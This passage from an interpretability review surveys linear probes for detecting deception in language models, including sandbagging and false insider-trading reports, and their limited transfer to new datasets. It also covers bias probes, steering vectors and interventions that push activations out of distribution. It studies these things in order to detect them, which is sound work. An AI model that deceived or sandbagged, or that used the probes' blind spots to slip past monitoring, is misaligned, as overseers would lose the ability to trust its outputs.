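The largest counts come from work on deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models from the Qwen family, including two DeepSeek reasoning versions, argue for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart, and the best exceeded 90% accuracy. The researchers then repeatedly removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones.

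The number of rounds can be much higher than the number of directions in which the classes differ. The difference between the averages of two classes is a single vector, but a probe trained on limited data finds it only approximately. Suppose the classes differ only in their averages, and each new probe has a cosine of 0.5 with the remaining difference. Removing the probe's direction then reduces the squared length of that difference by a quarter. After 16 rounds, about 1% of the original squared length remains, so counting rounds could give 16 dimensions when the classes differ along only one.

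Researchers could test how much this matters by simulating two classes that differ along one direction, with the same sample size and covariance as the real activations, and counting the rounds. Only rounds beyond that number in the real data would be evidence of additional directions. Boxo and colleagues also warn that asking a model to argue for a wrong answer may not capture real deception.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked how many directions a probe needs in order to transfer. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three other datasets, including one involving false reports about insider trading and one involving sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Probes that used all the activations reached AUROCs of 0.71 on the insider trading reports and 0.61 on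 sandbagging.

They then searched the top 100 principal components for the combination that transferred best. Between 8 and 15 components, depending on the dataset, raised these scores to 0.93 and 0.83. The same number of components chosen by variance did much worse on both. The useful components were not the ones with the most variance, which limits what we can learn about a property from the PR.

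The search used labelled examples from the new datasets, although the researchers measured the scores on other examples. So it shows that a small transferable subspace exists, but it doesn't give developers a way to find one for a kind of deception they have never seen. As a partial solution, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read examples for each component and judge which components described a general contrast. This recovered 78% of the improvement on the insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging.

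*Rift* (2026) reports much better transfer. A deception probe trained on a Qwen model also worked on two other model families, and probes trained on English lies scored a perfect AUROC in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Transfer between role-playing and a bluffing game averaged 0.82. However, controlling for length gave mixed results across model families, so some of that transfer may reflect a difference in length between lies and honest answers. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also finds that a direction can detect deception without controlling it.

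### When a weak probe means little

A probe can perform badly because the model does not represent a property or because the test is too weak to detect it. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) developed a theory to distinguish these cases for social bias. They assume that a share α of the texts contains a marker of a demographic group, such as "man" or "woman". They also assume that activations for the two groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, and that their means are s standard deviations apart. Activations for texts without a marker are centred midway between the two groups, and these texts have random labels.

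To derive the best possible AUROC, draw one text from each group. Both have markers with probability α², only one does with probability 2α(1 − α), and neither does with probability (1 − α)². Adding the chance of a correct ranking in each case gives

AUROC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. If s is 10 and every text has a marker, the AUROC is almost exactly 1. If only 30% do, it is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245, or about 0.755, although the model has not changed. Under these assumptions, no nonlinear probe could do better.

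Hai and Li tested this on six models for gender, race, religion and age bias. When every sentence had a marker, all 24 combinations of model and bias gave an AUROC of 1.000. When 30% of 300 sentences had markers, the values fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, slightly below the theoretical maximum. The predictions had a median error of 0.015 over the full range of α. With 300 sentences, a test can detect something only if at least 5–6% of them have markers. A harmfulness probe could weaken in the same way if its developers used openly harmful prompts but many real harmful requests gave little sign of their purpose.

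With n training examples and an intrinsic dimension of d, no training method can guarantee an error closer to the best possible than a constant times √(d/n). Doubling d therefore doubles the number of examples needed for the same guarantee. Hai and Li estimated d to be between 4.3 and 6.9 using MLE and cross-checked the estimate with TwoNN.

These estimates are the least secure part of the work. The sentences came from templates with 340 contexts, which limits how much the activations can vary. Both estimators underestimate high dimensions, as Hai and Li confirmed on artificial surfaces, so agreement between the estimators is weak support. The formula for AUROC does not contain d, the dimension of a class of activations, so its accurate predictions don't support the estimates either. In this theory, one direction separates the two groups as well as possible, whatever d is.

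The assumption that unmarked text is neutral also failed. Probes trained on sentences with gender markers partly distinguished stereotypically male from stereotypically female occupations in sentences without markers (AUROC 0.69 to 0.87). This did not affect the main test, because Hai and Li gave the unmarked sentences random labels. In natural text, the labels may follow the stereotypes, in which case the formula would need a correction.

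Researchers often split the same data into training and test sets several times and average the results, but these repeats don't increase the sample size. When Hai and Li treated five such repeats as independent, they detected a nonexistent signal in 22–37% of tests instead of the intended 5%.

### How the results fare on four checks

The studies differ in which of the earlier problems they avoid. The strongest evidence of agreement between measures would be compatible answers from two methods with different weaknesses, and none of the dimension estimates or direction counts clearly has that support.

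| Result | Sample size | Matched inputs | Agreement between measures | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant harm direction (Shah and colleagues) | Weak: 10 prompts per kind | No: harmful and harmless prompts from different sources | One measure at several thresholds | Weak: 65% accuracy |
| Distinct refusal directions (Joad and colleagues) | Modest: 32 prompts per class, with some repeats | Partly: mostly one harmless pool | Partly: a second method also found shared and separate features | Several source datasets and three models |
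| Lower local dimension for correct answers (Yin and colleagues) | 2,000 answers per dataset, but 500 neighbours each | No match for length | Two versions of one estimator | Yes: four datasets |
| Broad and narrow truth directions (Ying and colleagues) | Good: about 1,200 or more statements per type | Mostly: paired true and false statements | Two removal methods support a mixture, but not a total | Mixed: two kinds of lying need their own training data |
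| 20 to nearly 100 deception directions (Boxo and colleagues) | Uncertain without a simulated comparison | Partly: arguments for right and wrong answers to the same questions | One method | No: one type of task |
| 8 to 15 transferable components (Yoo and Skapars) | One model and one training dataset | Not matched across datasets | Choosing by variance or probe weights gave worse sets | Yes, but with labels from the new data |
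| Bias dimension of 4 to 7 (Hai and Li) | 680 marked sentences per kind of bias | Yes: pairs that differ only in the marker | Two estimators with the same downward bias | Paraphrases tested the separation, which roughly halved |

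## Do the directions with most variance control behaviour?

The directions with the most variance need not control behaviour, because a direction's effect also depends on how strongly later parts of the network respond to it. Suppose a later unit computes a weighted sum of the activations along the principal directions, w₁x₁ + … + w_Qx_Q. The variance of its output is

w₁²λ₁ + … + w_Q²λ_Q

The eigenvalue spectrum gives the variance λ along each direction, but not the direction's weight in the output. A direction with a variance of 1 and a weight of 10 contributes as much to the output as one with a variance of 100 and a weight of 1. A direction with a weight of zero contributes nothing, however large its variance.

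### A large direction that does nothing

Suppose a layer's activations have a variance of 100 along one direction, 10 along each of ten others and 1 along a twelfth. Only the activation along the twelfth direction affects the model's answer, which is "yes" if that activation is positive and "no" if it is negative. Both answers are equally common.

| Directions kept | Participation ratio (PR) | Correct answers |
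|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 3.67 | 100% |
| All but the decisive one | 3.64 | 50% |
| All but the largest | 10.2 | 100% |

The model's answers depend on a direction that holds 0.5% of the variance. Removing it reduces the model to guessing but lowers the PR by only 1%, whereas removing the direction with the most variance nearly triples the PR without changing any answers. Even a variance cutoff of 99% would exclude the direction the answers depend on.

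Real networks come close to this. When Li and colleagues removed the top ten principal directions from Pythia-1B's last layer, its accuracy on a science test did not fall.

Steering vectors show a similar mismatch. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how strongly three language models' outputs respond to small changes along different directions. The most sensitive directions held only 1–5% of a steering vector's squared length but caused a disproportionate share of its effect on next-token predictions.

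### Features that a network computes equally well

The clearest evidence comes from networks whose tasks the researchers designed. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on lists of 32 binary inputs. The network had to report an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. It learned to report both perfectly, including on new lists.

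In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained, using a regression from the feature's value to the activations. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%, although the network's final step treats the two in the same way. If the shares were exactly 50% and 5%, and the rest of the variance were spread thinly over many directions, the PR would be about 4.0. Removing the hard feature would lower it only to about 3.6, even though the network could then do just half of its task.

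To test whether these directions control the answers, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the regression's predicted activations with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing its answers about the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller change, as expected if its two values lie closer together. But when they kept only the top two principal components, the network's answers about the easy feature were still all correct, while its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

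The order of learning explains part of the imbalance. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's share of the variance continues to grow while the network learns the hard one. Training on the hard feature first only narrowed the gap. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in several ways. For example, a network can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking for "either but not both", or by checking for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". Each method produces different intermediate results. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every combination of its inputs, the gap disappeared.

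Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, though accuracy was again perfect on both. In transformers, features that came earlier in the model's output tended to explain more variance.

The bias does not always favour easy features. In some image networks, an object's shape accounted for more of the variance than its colour, although the networks learned colour faster, and one combination of training methods slightly favoured hard features. These were small networks with artificial tasks, so we can't assume the ratio of ten to one holds for language models. But the experiments show that a small share of the variance is poor evidence that a feature is unimportant.

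Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Someone without the key can learn almost nothing about the calculation from the stored patterns. The example shows that the geometry of a system's representations need not reveal its computation, although no one suggests that networks encrypt their activations.

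### Monkeys and new cursor mappings

Neuroscientists rarely know which directions of activity in a brain area affect its downstream targets. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem by building the readout themselves. They recorded 85–91 units, one per electrode, in the motor cortex of each of two monkeys. A brain-computer interface converted this activity into the velocity of a cursor, which the monkeys had to move to one of eight targets.

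At the start of each day, the researchers fitted a ten-dimensional subspace to the activity using factor analysis, which separates patterns shared among units from variation specific to single units. They call this subspace the intrinsic manifold, but it is flat, so ten is an embedding dimension. The interface then computed the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity from the activity's ten coordinates in the subspace. Activity along the other eight directions of the subspace did not move the cursor, however much it varied.

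Once a monkey could control the cursor well, the researchers changed the mapping in one of two ways:

- **Within the subspace:** they shuffled the ten shared patterns before computing the velocity. The monkey could regain control by using its existing patterns for different movements.
- **Outside the subspace:** they shuffled the units before computing the shared patterns. To regain control, the monkey had to produce new combinations of activity.

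Both changes impaired performance at first. Over several hundred trials, the monkeys largely recovered when the new mapping lay within the subspace, but recovered little when it lay outside. The difference was clear in both animals, over 42 sessions with mappings within the subspace and 54 with mappings outside it. When the original mapping returned, performance dropped briefly after the within-subspace sessions but not after the others. The drop was a sign that the monkeys had adapted to the new mapping.

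Sadtler and colleagues checked several other explanations for the difference. The two types of mapping were equally disruptive at first, lay at similar angles to the original, and required similar changes from individual units. For one monkey, they also chose from the same number of possible mappings of each type, about 3.6 million. This makes the subspace the most likely explanation.

The experiment therefore shows that the directions in which neurons normally vary together limit what an animal can learn within hours. It provides much less support for there being ten such directions. The best estimate of the dimension ranged from 4 to 16 across days, and the researchers used ten every day for consistency. They think another number in that range would probably have given similar results, and they make no claim about the "true" dimensionality of the motor cortex. Researchers could test the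 number by placing mappings along successively weaker shared patterns and seeing where learning begins to fail.

The limit may not be permanent. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that several days of practice could make mappings outside the subspace learnable, and *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* notes that users of such interfaces can slowly learn more than changes within the subspace. The subspace also does not fully describe what the neurons can do. *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* points out that estimating it from correlations discards the order in which patterns occur. A mapping could lie within the subspace and still require a sequence that the circuit cannot easily produce.

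The experiment tests which patterns the motor cortex can produce, not which ones normally move the arm, because the researchers decided what moved the cursor. In a language model, software can add any vector to the activations, so the difficulty is finding one that has the intended effect.

### Predicting whether steering will work

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested whether geometry can predict that effect. The study evaluated six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 38 sets of multiple-choice questions. Twenty-six sets covered personas such as agreeableness, five covered truthfulness and seven covered safety.

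For each question, they recorded the last token's activations with the desired answer and with the undesired one. The steering vector was the average difference between the two over half of the questions. They then added multiples of this vector on the other half and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the desired answer. Steerability is the slope of the line relating that shift to the multiple.

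They compared steerability with four measures of the activations used to build the vector. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of desired class + total variance of undesired class)

where μ is the steering vector. Alignment is the average cosine between μ and the difference for each individual question. The other two were manifold capacity and the intrinsic dimension of the individual differences, which they estimated with TwoNN. The table gives the correlations with steerability. The two right-hand columns combine all six models and remove average differences between datasets or between layers.

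| Measure | Range across six models | Dataset differences removed | Layer differences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The dimension estimate was a poor predictor of steerability. Its highest correlation, 0.39, accounts for only about 15% of the variation, compared with 67% for SNR at its best. A higher dimension also went with better steering on the safety and truthfulness questions, but with slightly worse steering on the persona questions in all six models.

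A simple calculation suggests why dimension matters so little here. Suppose the true difference between the classes has a length of 2, and the individual differences scatter around it with a total variance of 100. Averaging 400 of them leaves an error with a squared length of about 100/400, or 0.25, so the steering vector has a cosine of about 0.97 with the true direction. This cosine depends on the total variance, but it is nearly the same whether the scatter covers 50 directions or 1,000.

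Bhattarai and Alhanai's simulations are consistent with this. They generated activations with a known feature direction and measured how closely the steering vector matched it. The match had a rank correlation of 0.91 with SNR and −0.42 with intrinsic dimension. When they held the structure of the simulated features fixed, the typical correlation was almost zero with dimension and about 0.92 with SNR.

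The SNR result may be weaker than it looks. The researchers did not give the steering vectors equal lengths. A longer vector pushes the activations further for the same multiple, and SNR also rises with length, so length could explain part of the link between SNR and steerability. It is probably not the whole explanation, because in a check on the persona questions, SNR predicted steerability better than squared length alone in five of the six models. Steering with vectors of equal length would show how much length contributes. The study also has far fewer independent observations than data points, because each data point was one dataset at one layer and neighbouring layers have similar activations.

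*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also found that alignment and clear separation between classes predict successful steering. Neither result shows that every measure of dimension would fail. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test the PR, and TwoNN is unreliable in high dimensions. They also measured preferences between fixed answers, so a vector that scored well might still worsen a model's ordinary writing.

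### When the intervention creates its own effect

Intervening on a direction can show that it affects behaviour, which an eigenvalue spectrum cannot, but the result needs a fair comparison. In the study of line breaks in Llama-3.1-8B, removing three character-count directions did far more damage than removing three random ones. But three random directions out of 4,096 hold on average only 0.07% of the variance, so removing them hardly changes the activations. A stricter control would remove three unrelated directions with as much variance as the character-count directions.

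A more serious problem is that an intervention can produce activations that never occur naturally. The variance along a direction shows how far activations normally move along it. In the example with twelve directions, a push of ten units is one standard deviation along the direction with the most variance but ten standard deviations along the decisive one. The model may respond strongly to a push along the decisive direction even if it never responds that way on real prompts.

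In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common types of intervention moved activations away from their natural distribution. Even exchanging values between real activations can do this. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

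Leaving the natural range is harmless if the change doesn't affect the next layer. But Grant and colleagues also constructed a small network in which doing so gives a misleading result. One of its units is active only when x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ is above zero. Class A consists of the points (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The sum is zero or negative for all four points, so the unit is inactive for each of them. The steering vector from B to A, the difference between their averages, is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B point gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the sum is 0.5. This activates the unit, which alone makes the network classify the point as A.

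Steering appears to have worked, but through a unit that neither class normally uses. An intervention can also seem safe in one context and change the answer in another, so testing on one kind of prompt is not enough. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from natural activations when they fitted interventions. In a Llama-based model, this brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing the intervention's accuracy. They caution that this reduces the risk of activating unused units but does not remove it.

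*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves more generally that, under realistic assumptions, a steered activation has zero probability of exactly matching one from any prompt. Because the activations from all possible prompts are separate points, a steering vector almost never leads from one to another. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a user could cause the same behaviour with a prompt.

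However, the theorem doesn't cover how far an activation is from natural ones, which is more informative than the lack of an exact match. A shift of one part in a billion would also miss every natural activation, but would probably have no effect. Mishra and colleagues searched for matching prompts in three models and found none that came close. *Why Steering Works* (2026) includes distance in its account of steering by assuming that a model's abilities decline as its activations move further from the natural surface. The theorem also concerns internal activations, and a prompt might lead to the same answer through different ones.

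Neuroscientists have the same problem when they stimulate neurons directly. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes stimulation that stays within a circuit's natural patterns as an emerging challenge. Staying within natural patterns is easier in a language model, because researchers can record as many natural activations as they need and limit each push to the range they find. They can also look for prompts whose activations already differ along the direction. These prompts will differ in other ways too, so comparing them cannot establish the cause on its own. But if behaviour changes across the prompts in the same way as it does under a small push, the direction probably affects behaviour that way in the model's normal processing.
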